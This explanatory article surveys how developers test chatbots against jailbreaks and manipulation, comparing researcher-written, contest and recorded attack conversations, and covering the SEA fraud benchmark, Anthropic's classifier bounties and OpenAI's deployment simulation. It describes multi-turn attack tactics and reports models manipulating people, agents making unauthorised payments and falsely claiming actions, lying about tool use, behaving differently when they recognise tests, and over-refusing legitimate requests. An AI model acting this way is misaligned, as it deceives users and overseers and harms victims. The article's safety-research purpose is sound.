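# Researcher-Written Attack Conversations and Real Attempts to Manipulate AI Systems

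## Authored, commissioned and recorded attacks

Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on large language models, which produce text in reply to text. They train the models to refuse certain requests, and many add separate filters that read conversations and block parts of them. Some users try to get around both, so developers attack their own systems before release, largely with conversations written by researchers or by another language model on researchers' instructions. Developers use the results to estimate how well a system will withstand attacks after release. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how the written conversations compare with what people send.

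A manipulation attempt is a user's effort, over one or more messages, to get an AI system to do what its rules forbid. A jailbreak is an attempt that targets the model's safety training, or the prompt used in such an attempt. A multi-turn attack spreads the effort over several user messages, each of which may look harmless on its own.

In a hypothetical case, a shop's chatbot has been told never to give out discount codes. An authored attack on it might have three messages, each a step towards getting a code. The user first asks what kinds of promotion online shops run. The user then explains, in a well-formed sentence, that they are a marketing student and want to know how shops create discount codes. Finally, they ask for one code that currently works, as an example for an essay.

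A real customer might start by sincerely asking "hi is the blue kettel back in stock". Two messages later, the customer complains that the old kettle leaks, then writes "my sister got 20% off last wk whats the code". The chatbot declines. The customer complains more about the leak and asks whether a five-week-old kettle can still be returned (the shop's limit is thirty days). The customer then claims that "ur colleague on the phone said its fine", which may be true, and finally offers to forget the return "if u just give me the code". The customer's goal has moved from a purchase to a discount to a refund and back to the discount, with an honest complaint mixed in throughout. Anyone labeling the conversation must decide at which message the manipulation attempt begins, and that is hard to determine.

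### Human-written and real are different things

Adversarial conversations are authored, commissioned or recorded. Researchers write authored attacks themselves or instruct a model to write them. Commissioned attacks come from people recruited, paid or invited to attack a system. Recorded attacks come from records of people using a system for their own purposes. The word "human" covers both commissioned and recorded attacks, which causes a lot of confusion.

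The best-known commissioned collection is Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, from the data company Scale AI. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) a chat window and 240 forbidden behaviours from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests. Each tester had at most 30 minutes per behaviour. If the first tester got only part of an answer, a second started afresh, and if a reviewer rejected the result, a third did the same. A model made the final decision on whether the attack had worked. All the testers were American or Canadian, native English speakers and university graduates, and the vast majority had already tested at least three leading models before those models were released.

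Human testers typed these attacks and broke defences that had stopped most automated attacks. But the researchers set the goals and limited the time, and the testers had no use for the answers. Li and colleagues point out that a malicious person could take longer and would usually want a few harmful things rather than 240 assorted ones. On a separate set of biosecurity questions, the testers had no technical background in the field and struggled to make progress in half an hour, so the researchers had to lift the time limit.

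Two contests at DEF CON, the hacker conference in Las Vegas, produced the other large commissioned sets. The first, in August 2023, drew 2,244 people, by the count in the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. They exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. Contestants had 50 minutes for 21 set tasks, and winners received a graphics card, as *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* describes. AI Village, one of the organisers, later wrote in *Generative Red Team 3* that the format had not uncovered any unknown flaws.

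The 2024 contest paid cash for reports of flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and it shows how much payment rules can affect the attacks people submit. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), written by the contest's judges, recounts that they first wanted evidence of systematic failure but kept receiving single prompts that had worked once. They introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts. Participants then sent in so many jailbreaks that by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them and would only consider jailbreaks that showed a general failure, for $500. One security engineer, who had benefited from the $50 awards and was frustrated when jailbreaks no longer earned them, adapted his method and left with $2,350. Attacks collected on the first afternoon would look different from those collected on the second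 day, even with the same participants and model.

Commissioned sets also contain conversations that are not attacks. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) read a sample of conversations from both contests and from a site where users shared their chats. Most contained no jailbreak attempt; people were asking general-knowledge questions or trying the system out.

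### How researchers build an authored attack

Details vary between laboratories, but the work usually has five steps, and each step removes some of the variety found in real use.

1. The researchers choose a forbidden goal, usually from a list. Goals that nobody thought to list drop out, and so does the user who has no fixed goal, like the customer with the kettle.

2. They choose a tactic. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, trained a detector, a classifier that flags conversations as attacks, on 48,339 attack conversations in eight categories. About half of them (24,392) wrap the request in a respectable frame such as journalism or fiction. The smallest category, in which the last message asks for an innocent discussion in a harmful form, has 253. Those proportions describe the collection.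 They give no clue to how often users do either thing.

3. They write the messages, or have a model generate them. Models that start from the same seed examples turn out conversations with the same skeleton. Hu and colleagues found this enough of a problem that they discarded any test conversation whose first or last user message also occurred in the training data. One of the collections they drew on, Red Queen, has exactly five turns in every conversation. Typing errors, digressions and changes of language are missing unless someone asks for them.

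4. They run the target, the system under test. Some send a fixed script whatever the system replies, so the simulated attacker can never take offence, give up or spot an opening. Others have a model compose each message after reading the last reply. The target may also differ from the product that users meet. Li and colleagues attacked models with a one-sentence system prompt and no outer filter. At DEF CON in 2024, McGregor and colleagues discovered while processing reports that the organisers had connected OLMo to its safety filter in a more permissive way than intended, which made jailbreaks easier.

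5. They judge the reply. A person or another model decides whether the answer contains the forbidden material. Some collections then keep only the successes, as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks does, and that removes the refusals, the half-answers and the people who lost interest.

The origin of a conversation becomes harder to trace once it passes from one collection into another. Hu and colleagues describe the external sets in their benchmark as attacks "actually attempted against deployed systems". One of those sets, by Gibbs and colleagues, hides forbidden words behind a cipher, and Li and colleagues describe it as automated. Gibbs and colleagues may well have sent these attacks to deployed systems, but an attack that researchers send to a live product is still authored and isn't evidence of what users do.

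### The public collections

The most accurate test would use traffic from the companies that run the chatbots. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) explain in *JailbreaksOverTime* that privacy restrictions prevent outside researchers from using this traffic. These researchers instead work with a handful of public collections.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the transcripts. Users needed no account. About 41% of the conversations go beyond one exchange and 3.7% go beyond ten. Many of the jailbreak prompts are exact copies of texts that circulate online, so attackers are often using someone else's words. The most frequent one occurs 3,903 times but comes from only 211 users, counting each IP address as one user. Of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, 88.5% were sexual, a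 concentration that a list of forbidden goals spread evenly across categories would not reproduce.

LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a free website where visitors could compare 25 models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, report about 210,000 IP addresses and clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted in bulk. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users try adversarial and explicit prompts early. The dataset therefore fits imperfectly in the recorded group, because many visitors had come to see what the models would do, even though nobody had given them a brief. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, which had little or no safety training and so offered little resistance, and only 7,304 were with GPT-4.

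JailbreakHub is a collection of prompts rather than conversations. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered them from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets, and mostly relied on the platforms' own tags to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. Three people who checked a sample of 400 prompts agreed with one another almost perfectly, but Piet and colleagues called the labels inaccurate and relabelled the jailbreaks by hand. They also objected that the ordinary prompts come from forums for prompt enthusiasts and so don't represent well what people type into a chatbot.

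| Collection | Origin | Dates | Size | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Recorded; free chatbot in return for consent | 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024 | 1,039,785 conversations | Zhao and colleagues |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Recorded; free model-comparison site | April to August 2023 | 1 million conversations | Zheng and colleagues |
| JailbreakHub | Prompts that users shared online | December 2022 to December 2023 | 1,405 jailbreak prompts among 15,140 | Shen and colleagues |
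| Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks | Commissioned; professional testers | Published 2024 | 537 conversations, 2,912 prompts | Li and colleagues |
| DEF CON 2023 | Commissioned; contest with set tasks | August 2023 | 17,469 conversations | Business Wire |
| DEF CON 2024 | Commissioned; cash for flaw reports | August 2024 | 200 reports from 495 participants | McGregor and colleagues |

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* describes the 2023 contest data as "semi-public". Creo and colleagues worked with 6,399 conversations from that contest, about a third of the total. They had 72,050 from the 2024 contest, because the organisers logged every prompt, not only those that ended up in reports.

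Most of this material dates from 2023 and 2024. A larger edition of WildChat runs to July 2025, but its later months contain huge spikes in traffic, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the conversations from before September 2024. Hugging Face's *sharetrawl* is newer and contains 244,484 shared conversations from nine platforms, including 104,778 from 2026, but it has its own selection bias because people choose which chats to share.

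Recorded collections don't identify which users were attacking. Zheng and colleagues count a conversation as a jailbreak "attempt" if a moderation tool flagged any user message in it, and as a "success" if the tool flagged any reply. Creo and colleagues use a similar rule and acknowledge that it ignores intent. Such rules can count a user who swears at the model as an attacker and miss a manipulator who is polite. They would not count either of the kettle shop conversations as an attempt.

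### Three measures

Suppose a test set contains four attacks and five legitimate conversations. One of the four attacks on the target succeeds, so the attack success rate is 25%. A detector scores each conversation from 0 to 1, giving the attacks 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the legitimate conversations 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the detector flags everything above 0.5, it catches three of the four attacks (75% recall) and wrongly flags one of the five legitimate conversations (a 20% false-positive rate).

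Those two detector figures change with the threshold, but the AUC does not, because it is the chance that a random attack scores above a random legitimate conversation. Four attacks and five legitimate conversations make 20 pairs. The attacks outscore 5, 5, 4 and 3 of the legitimate conversations, which is 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an attempt, because more tries raise the rate even if the model stays the same. Li and colleagues counted a behaviour as broken if any of up to three people succeeded. For the automated attacks, they also report a combined figure that counts a behaviour as broken if any of six methods worked.

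A detector's test results can mislead if attacks are more common in the test than in use. Hu and colleagues report a recall of 92.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.8% on a benchmark in which 41.7% of the conversations are attacks. About 96 in 100 flags on that benchmark are correct. If only one conversation in a thousand were an attack, a million conversations would contain 1,000 attacks. The same detector would catch 921 of them and wrongly flag about 28,000 legitimate conversations, so about 3 in 100 flags would be correct. This is why Piet and colleagues also report results at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would produce about one false alarm for each attack. This arithmetic assumes that the legitimate conversations in the test are like those in use.

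Before the 2024 contest, the organisers warned participants in AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* that a single example can show where to look for a flaw, but proving the flaw takes a representative dataset. Researchers disagree about what such a dataset should represent. Some prefer controlled scenarios because they can fix the goal and change one thing at a time, which matters more to them than whether anyone would ever type the scenario. Others want the test to match recorded traffic, including its spelling mistakes. A third group worries mainly about the rare person who studies a defence and keeps trying to get past it, and considers average traffic a poor model because almost nobody in it is trying very hard.

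## The case for attacks written by researchers

Suppose the kettle shop switches its chatbot to a new model and wants to know whether the new one guards its discount codes better. Running the same 200 written attacks against both models would be a fairer test than comparing last month's conversations with this month's, because a sale may have brought in different customers and some regulars may have learned what works. Any difference in the results would come from the models or from chance, since a model may answer the same message differently twice. Replaying last month's real conversations would work less well, because each customer was reacting to what the old chatbot had said.

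Written attacks also let a tester change one thing at a time. In the marketing-student attack, researchers could replace "marketing student" with "shop employee", keep every other word the same and see whether the chatbot gives in more often. Real customers who claim to be employees probably also differ in tone, persistence and what they ask for, so researchers couldn't tell from the shop's records which of these mattered.

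This defense of written attacks doesn't require them to look like real conversations. A crash test shows which of two cars protects its driver better in that kind of collision, even though few road accidents look like the test.

### Attacks that records rarely contain

Hu and colleagues added synthetic conversations to their detector's benchmark because no single collection covered all known multi-turn strategies. They wanted to vary how long a conversation ran and how quickly it escalated. They also wanted two kinds of attack that existing collections hardly contain: a single hostile message late in an innocent conversation, and a final message that asks for an innocent discussion to be recast in a harmful form. They also needed innocent conversations that resemble attacks, such as a long, polite exchange in which the questions grow increasingly specific.

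The need for innocent lookalikes is the most persuasive of these reasons. Ordinary conversations rarely resemble attacks, so a detector can have a low false-positive rate on them without being tested on hard cases. The argument from rare attacks is less clear-cut. An attack may be missing from collections because nobody gathered it, or because people seldom try it. Hu and colleagues also trained their detector on synthetic examples of the same two rare kinds of attack. They removed overlapping conversations from the test, but good results on those kinds still show mainly that the detector recognises patterns they had already thought of.

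Developers can't wait for real examples before testing for the most severe harms. A year of records may not contain a single request for help with a chemical weapon, and the first one to appear may be the one that leads to serious harm. Most of WildChat's flagged messages are sexual, so a test that sampled them in proportion would reveal very little about how a system handles requests about weapons.

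### Experiments that would be wrong to run on people

Google DeepMind used synthetic conversations partly for an ethical reason, in a study of the reverse problem, in which AI systems manipulate people. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About two thirds of them discussed a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which tried to sway them towards a position the researchers had chosen. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in half of these conversations, and in the other half they gave it the goal and told it not to deceive. An ethics committee supervised the study, participants risked only small bonuses, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

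The team also ran conversations in which a language model, called a simulated user, played the participant. It played four characters, who knew either a lot or a little about the subject and tended either to accept the AI's advice or to resist it. No person would see Gemini's replies, so the researchers could instruct Gemini to behave worse than would have been acceptable with human participants. They could also produce many more conversations.

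In the policy discussions, a judge model found manipulative techniques in 64.5% of Gemini's replies to simulated users and 30.3% of its replies to real people when Gemini's instructions called for them. When the instructions gave only the goal, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. With both simulated and real users, the rate was higher when the instructions called for manipulation, and the three most common techniques were the same, but the rates were more than twice as high with simulated users. Akbulut and colleagues think the rates probably differ because simulated participants behave differently from real ones, and they base their main findings on the real conversations.

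A simulated user also can't show whether a person would have changed their mind. Counting the techniques a model uses is a poor substitute for measuring that. Gemini used them far more often when told to, but the two groups of real people in the policy study didn't differ significantly in how often they changed their beliefs.

### A benchmark of simulated fraud

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that shows how much researchers can control when they write the whole setting. It tests AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to operate other software on someone's behalf, for example to pay bills or book trips. The attacker is an outsider who writes to the agent while pretending to be someone else, such as the user's mother, and the user is the victim.

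The researchers built simulated versions of more than 30 applications, including Alipay and WeChat for the Chinese tasks and PayPal and Gmail for the English ones. The agent can also use a contact list, a password manager and a browser. All of these draw on the profile of one fictional user, which includes relatives, bank balances, prescriptions and passwords in more detail than researchers could publish about a real person.

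The 320 attack tasks cover five scenarios in each of eight areas of life, at four levels of difficulty and in two languages. Each took about an hour to design, and the team drew on documented fraud cases and consulted anti-fraud specialists. A task specifies whom the attacker impersonates, what the attacker knows and a series of requests that starts small and grows. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 plays the attacker and any accomplices. As the attacker, it adapts to the agent's replies and stops after five refusals in a row. An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised payment or leaks credentials, which the researchers can check directly in the simulated applications' logs.

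All 11 models failed some of the tasks. In Chinese, the attack success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small model. In English, where the researchers did not test GPT-6, it ranged from 38.8% against Gemini-3.1 to 94.4% against Seed-2.0. The agents already had instructions to verify suspicious requests through an independent channel, but in the Chinese tasks they checked only about one in seven of the claims they could have checked.

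He and colleagues made the best use of the benchmark's control when they added five security rules to the agent's instructions and changed nothing else. On the Chinese tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from 61.8% to 36.9% against GLM-5 and from 18.1% to 0.6% against GPT-5.4. But GLM-5 also made more false claims about actions it had taken (221, up from 187). An agent might say it had called the police without calling anyone. The team also wrote legitimate requests to check whether agents had simply become unhelpful. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of the Chinese ones without the rules and 55% with them.

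These legitimate requests are too easy to tell from attacks because they are calm, while many of the attacks rely on urgency and emotional pressure. An agent could score well on both by refusing anything that sounds urgent, but it would then also refuse to send money to a mother who really is in the hospital.

The difficulty levels don't isolate causes as well as the security-rules comparison does. Attacks succeed much more often from the third level on, and He and colleagues attribute this to the agent no longer being able to check the attacker's story. But at that level the attacker also knows far more about the user and makes a longer series of requests for larger sums. Comparing the third and fourth levels isolates the effect of checking better, because the attacker knows the same things at both. The only change is that relatives who were unreachable at the third level are accomplices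 at the fourth and confirm the story. In one English task at the fourth level, DeepSeek-v4 contacted all five available sources, accepted what they said and sent $6,550.

GPT-5.4 improvises, so the attacks differ from run to run. The researchers ran six small batches of tasks three times each, and the standard deviation of a batch's success rate across its three runs averaged 7.1 percentage points. The full set is much larger, so its overall rates should be steadier, but small gaps between models may still mean little.

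GPT-5.4 drives every attack, and He and colleagues acknowledge that another model might use different tactics and get different success rates. GPT-5.4 is also one of the targets, and the results can't show whether a model is better or worse at resisting its own style of persuasion. The researchers list other limits. The benchmark covers only text in two languages, and its applications lack some real-world safeguards, such as multi-factor authentication and delayed payments. An agent that recognises the simulation as a test may also be more careful than it would be with real money. The tasks are based on fraud cases with human victims, and criminals who target agents may not need a cover story such as a sick father.

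Tasks designed by humans were much more effective than tasks designed by models, succeeding against Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best model-designed set. The model-designed tasks opened with requests for implausibly large sums and referred to facts that weren't in the user's profile. However, the models had received only a subject area and a difficulty level, while the human designers had fraud cases, specialists and an hour per task. The gap is therefore weak evidence of what a model could write with the same help.

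### From written attacks to human attackers

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to resist attacks designed by GPT-5.4, then tested it on the human-designed tasks. The attack success rate in Chinese fell from 84.3% to 38.8%. The training carried over to tasks from a different source, but GPT-5.4 was the attacker in both training and testing.

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) has a similar limit. It examined whether tests that need little computing could predict how well models would withstand a collection of automated attacks that needs much more. They could, and even undisguised harmful requests were useful predictors, although they seldom worked as attacks. This could save developers a great deal of computing. But because the larger collection was automated too, the study only shows that one synthetic test can predict another, and leaves open whether either predicts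 what people can do.

Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to protect its Claude models, provide better evidence because people attacked the classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals and permits explanations of school chemistry. A language model wrote questions and answers for each category. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these, applied known jailbreak methods to them, and had a model generate more attacks, some of them multi-turn. They used this data to train one classifier to check the user's message and another to check Claude's answer as it appears and stop it partway if necessary. Some of the harmless examples came from outside contractors, so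 the data was not entirely synthetic.

Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000. The participants had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report appeared to show a success, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let participants keep reading briefly after the classifier had flagged an answer.

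The prototype also refused far more often than later versions. Sharma and colleagues later trained a new version for chemical weapons, which raised refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, Claude refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with these classifiers and 14% without them. But the people in the bounty programme had attacked and failed to break the prototype, not the new version that ordinary users could tolerate.

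Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), a second Anthropic team, retested the earlier design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found serious weaknesses. They used eight questions and called a vulnerability high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. They then built three successive replacements.

| System | Attack effort | Outcome | Effect on ordinary conversations |
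|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Over 3,000 hours (estimate) | No attack answered all ten questions at half detail | Refused far more than later versions |
| Earlier design, retested | 695,000 queries | 13 high-risk vulnerabilities; 4 answered all eight questions at half detail | Set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 queries | 2 high-risk vulnerabilities; 1 answered all eight | Set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat |
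| Two-stage version | 569,000 queries | 5 high-risk vulnerabilities; none answered all eight in detail similar to an unprotected model | Second stage set to flag 0.1% of WildChat |
| Final version | Over 1,700 hours | No attack answered all eight in detail comparable to an unprotected model | Flagged 0.05% of real traffic |

The four attacks that got answers to every question in the retest took an average of 27 hours to find. The prototype refused more than the retested system, so the first result may still have been right about the prototype. But it was a poor predictor of how the same design would do once Anthropic had tuned it to refuse less.

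Some of the improvements in the table are uncertain. At the earlier design's rate, 226,000 queries would have revealed about four high-risk vulnerabilities. The single classifier had two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The result for the final version is stronger than the 2025 result because the human attacks and the traffic figure are for the same system. Anthropic ran this version in the background on real traffic, and it flagged about one exchange in 2,000. The result still calls for caution because experts outside the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the previous, two-stage version, although participants in the programme found none. The experts used automated tools and substantial effort. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

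The Anthropic work is good evidence that a filter trained largely on written attacks can stop many attacks that people invent. It is weaker evidence that tests made of written attacks predict how often human attackers will succeed. To show that, researchers would have to rank several systems by their results on a suite of written attacks, then have people attack the same systems and see whether the ranking holds. The attackers were also commissioned, so the work doesn't show how well the classifiers stop people with purposes of their own.

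Cunningham and colleagues also used real conversations to measure how often their classifiers would interfere with legitimate users. They set the thresholds on WildChat and checked the final version on Anthropic's own traffic. This was a sensible precaution, because some detectors that do well on researcher-written attacks do badly on real conversations.

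## The case for testing on recorded conversations

The kettle shop could use a suite of 200 written attacks to find out which of two models protects its discount codes better. But the number of codes the better model will give away next month also depends on how many customers try to get one and how they go about it. To estimate that number, the shop would need to use last month's conversations, because they are the closest it has to next month's.

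People who favour recorded conversations want tests to reflect what users send, including everyday messages such as greetings, in roughly the same proportions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI develop this view in detail in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They argue that written tests may cover too few uses and contain a far higher proportion of difficult prompts than real traffic. Models can also often recognise written tests and may then behave differently. When a model was asked to tell tests from real conversations, it mistook only about one in twenty real conversations for tests.

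### Tactics taken from user logs

An earlier project, *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), used recorded conversations as raw material for written attacks. The researchers took single-exchange conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, and kept about 16,850 prompts that got a harmful answer from a model with little safety training. They read about 200 of these prompts and listed 35 tactics. They then used GPT-4 to search the whole set for those tactics and new ones, and found about 105,000 uses, which fell into about 5,700 clusters. Users' tactics included putting a content warning in front of the harmful material and disguising it as humour.

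A language model then used several tactics at a time to rewrite plain harmful requests from HarmBench. The resulting attacks combine tactics devised by users, goals chosen by researchers and wording written by a model. Against GPT-4, they succeeded on 79.9% of the requests, compared with 78.6% for PAIR, an automated method in which a model revises its own attacks. The gap was wider when the researchers looked for up to five distinct successful attacks on each request within 30 tries. The average success rate was then 60.1%, compared with 44.9% for PAIR. Real users evidently know a wider range of tricks than an automated attacker finds by itself.

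The count of 5,700 clusters probably partly reflects the size of the set, since a larger set usually contains more tactics. A set of 666 jailbreak prompts from an existing collection yielded 510 clusters, which is more per prompt. The researchers' selection method also excluded multi-turn attacks, attacks that the moderation tool missed, and attacks that failed against the weak model. The clusters are useful for finding new tactics, but researchers can't use them to estimate how often users try to manipulate a chatbot or how often they succeed.

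### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues leave the users' words unchanged in their method, deployment simulation. At the kettle shop, for example, a customer might have sent six messages to the old chatbot. The shop would pick one at random, say the fourth, and delete everything after it, including the old chatbot's answer. The new, unreleased model would then write its own answer to the fourth message.

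OpenAI does this with a large random sample of ChatGPT conversations, after automatically removing identifying details. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking. For each known kind, another model marks the answers that show it, following fixed grading instructions. If it marks 16 answers in 100,000, OpenAI forecasts the same rate after release. OpenAI later applies the same instructions to real conversations with the released model and compares the two rates.

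The same grader produces both numbers, so a match shows that the replayed conversations resemble the real ones, but not that either number is right. A grader that misses some subtle kind of deception will miss it both before and after release.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5 and three of its successors, from August 2025 to March 2026. It considers 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

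Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The April forecasts were therefore blind, although the model was already in use. They ranged from nearly exact to badly wrong, as these six show (all rates are per 100,000 answers):

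| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

### How well the forecasts did

A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly wants to know what will get worse. OpenAI had been judging this partly with "challenging prompts", real conversations selected because earlier models had handled them badly. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with deployment simulation on nine kinds of forbidden content across three releases, a total of 27 predictions. Among the cases where the true rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction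 correctly in 92% and the challenging prompts in 54%.

There were only 13 such cases, so the percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts concern extremism. No model gave a forbidden answer to the selected extremism prompts, so the method predicted no change. Deployment simulation's lead is smaller when extremism is excluded, with nine correct predictions out of ten against seven. It is also smaller over all 27 predictions, with 20 correct against 16.

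Both methods in this comparison use recorded conversations, and the result is evidence that a random sample of them forecasts better than a selection of difficult ones. Williams and colleagues considered the difficult selection a strong alternative because it came from real users, but they didn't test how well researcher-written attacks would have forecast the same rates.

The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.91 across 60 pairs (20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases). Williams and colleagues calculated it on a logarithmic scale, which keeps the most common misbehaviours from dominating. This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because measured rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, and any method that separates common misbehaviours from rare ones will score well over such a wide range. On the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the forecasts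 correlate with the outcomes at about 0.88, while using GPT-5.2's measured rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

Williams and colleagues' main preregistered hypothesis was that deployment simulation would forecast misbehaviour better than assuming that nothing changes from one model to the next. They scored each forecast by how unlikely the measured count would have been if the forecast were right. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but not on average, so the results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

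They attribute this partly to GPT-5.4 behaving much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, which makes "no change" a good guess, and partly to a fixed bias in the simulation. Where the true rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of 11 cases. Where it changed less, the simulation was closer in 3 of 9. This split favors the simulation, because it picks out the cases in which "no change" has to be wrong, and nobody knows before a release which cases those will be. But assuming no change can never predict an increase, whereas the simulation forecast almost exactly the rough tripling in lying about tools between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

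A second registered hypothesis was that the simulation would estimate rates better than the challenging prompts. The final analysis supported it (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation because, after seeing the results, they found and corrected an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. They also corrected a copying error that had favoured their method in the comparison with GPT-5.2's old rates. Both corrections weakened their case, which is some reason to trust the rest of the analysis.

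### Why some forecasts missed

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

A forecast can be wrong because users have changed or because the replay was unrealistic. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and had it replay its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the replay. They also compared this replay with the earlier one, in which GPT-5.4 had answered messages that people sent to GPT-5.2. The two replays differed only in the conversations.

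Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The replay ran the model through different software from the system that serves ChatGPT users, which Williams and colleagues suspect was the main cause. They have since fixed this.

The finding suggests that last month's users can be a useful guide to next month's. But the GPT-5 models were similar products released within months of each other, so users had little reason to change their habits. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same after a big change in what a model can do. Even under a single model, rates often varied more over time than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's updates to the model's instructions may explain part of that. A small group of attackers could also easily have changed their methods without noticeably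 affecting the totals for all users.

### Replaying agents

Replaying a recorded conversation is harder when the model also takes actions. A coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests over a network, and the files it worked on last month have changed since. Running an unreleased model on live systems would risk causing the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. To make the responses believable, they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

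They then showed a judge model two endings of the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, with all of it. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge in turn, which made the judge harder to fool. But both ran on GPT-5.4, and a different model or a person might notice things that GPT-5.4 doesn't. The sessions also came only from cases where the researchers had the complete code.

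OpenAI has continued to use the method. A news article, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, reports that deployment simulation revealed many of the misbehaviours OpenAI disclosed for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, describes a replay of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that the result mainly concerns risks inside the company, because outside customers use its models differently.

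### A public stand-in for private logs

Outsiders can't repeat any of this on ChatGPT traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether a public collection would work instead. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which Zhao and colleagues had collected in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

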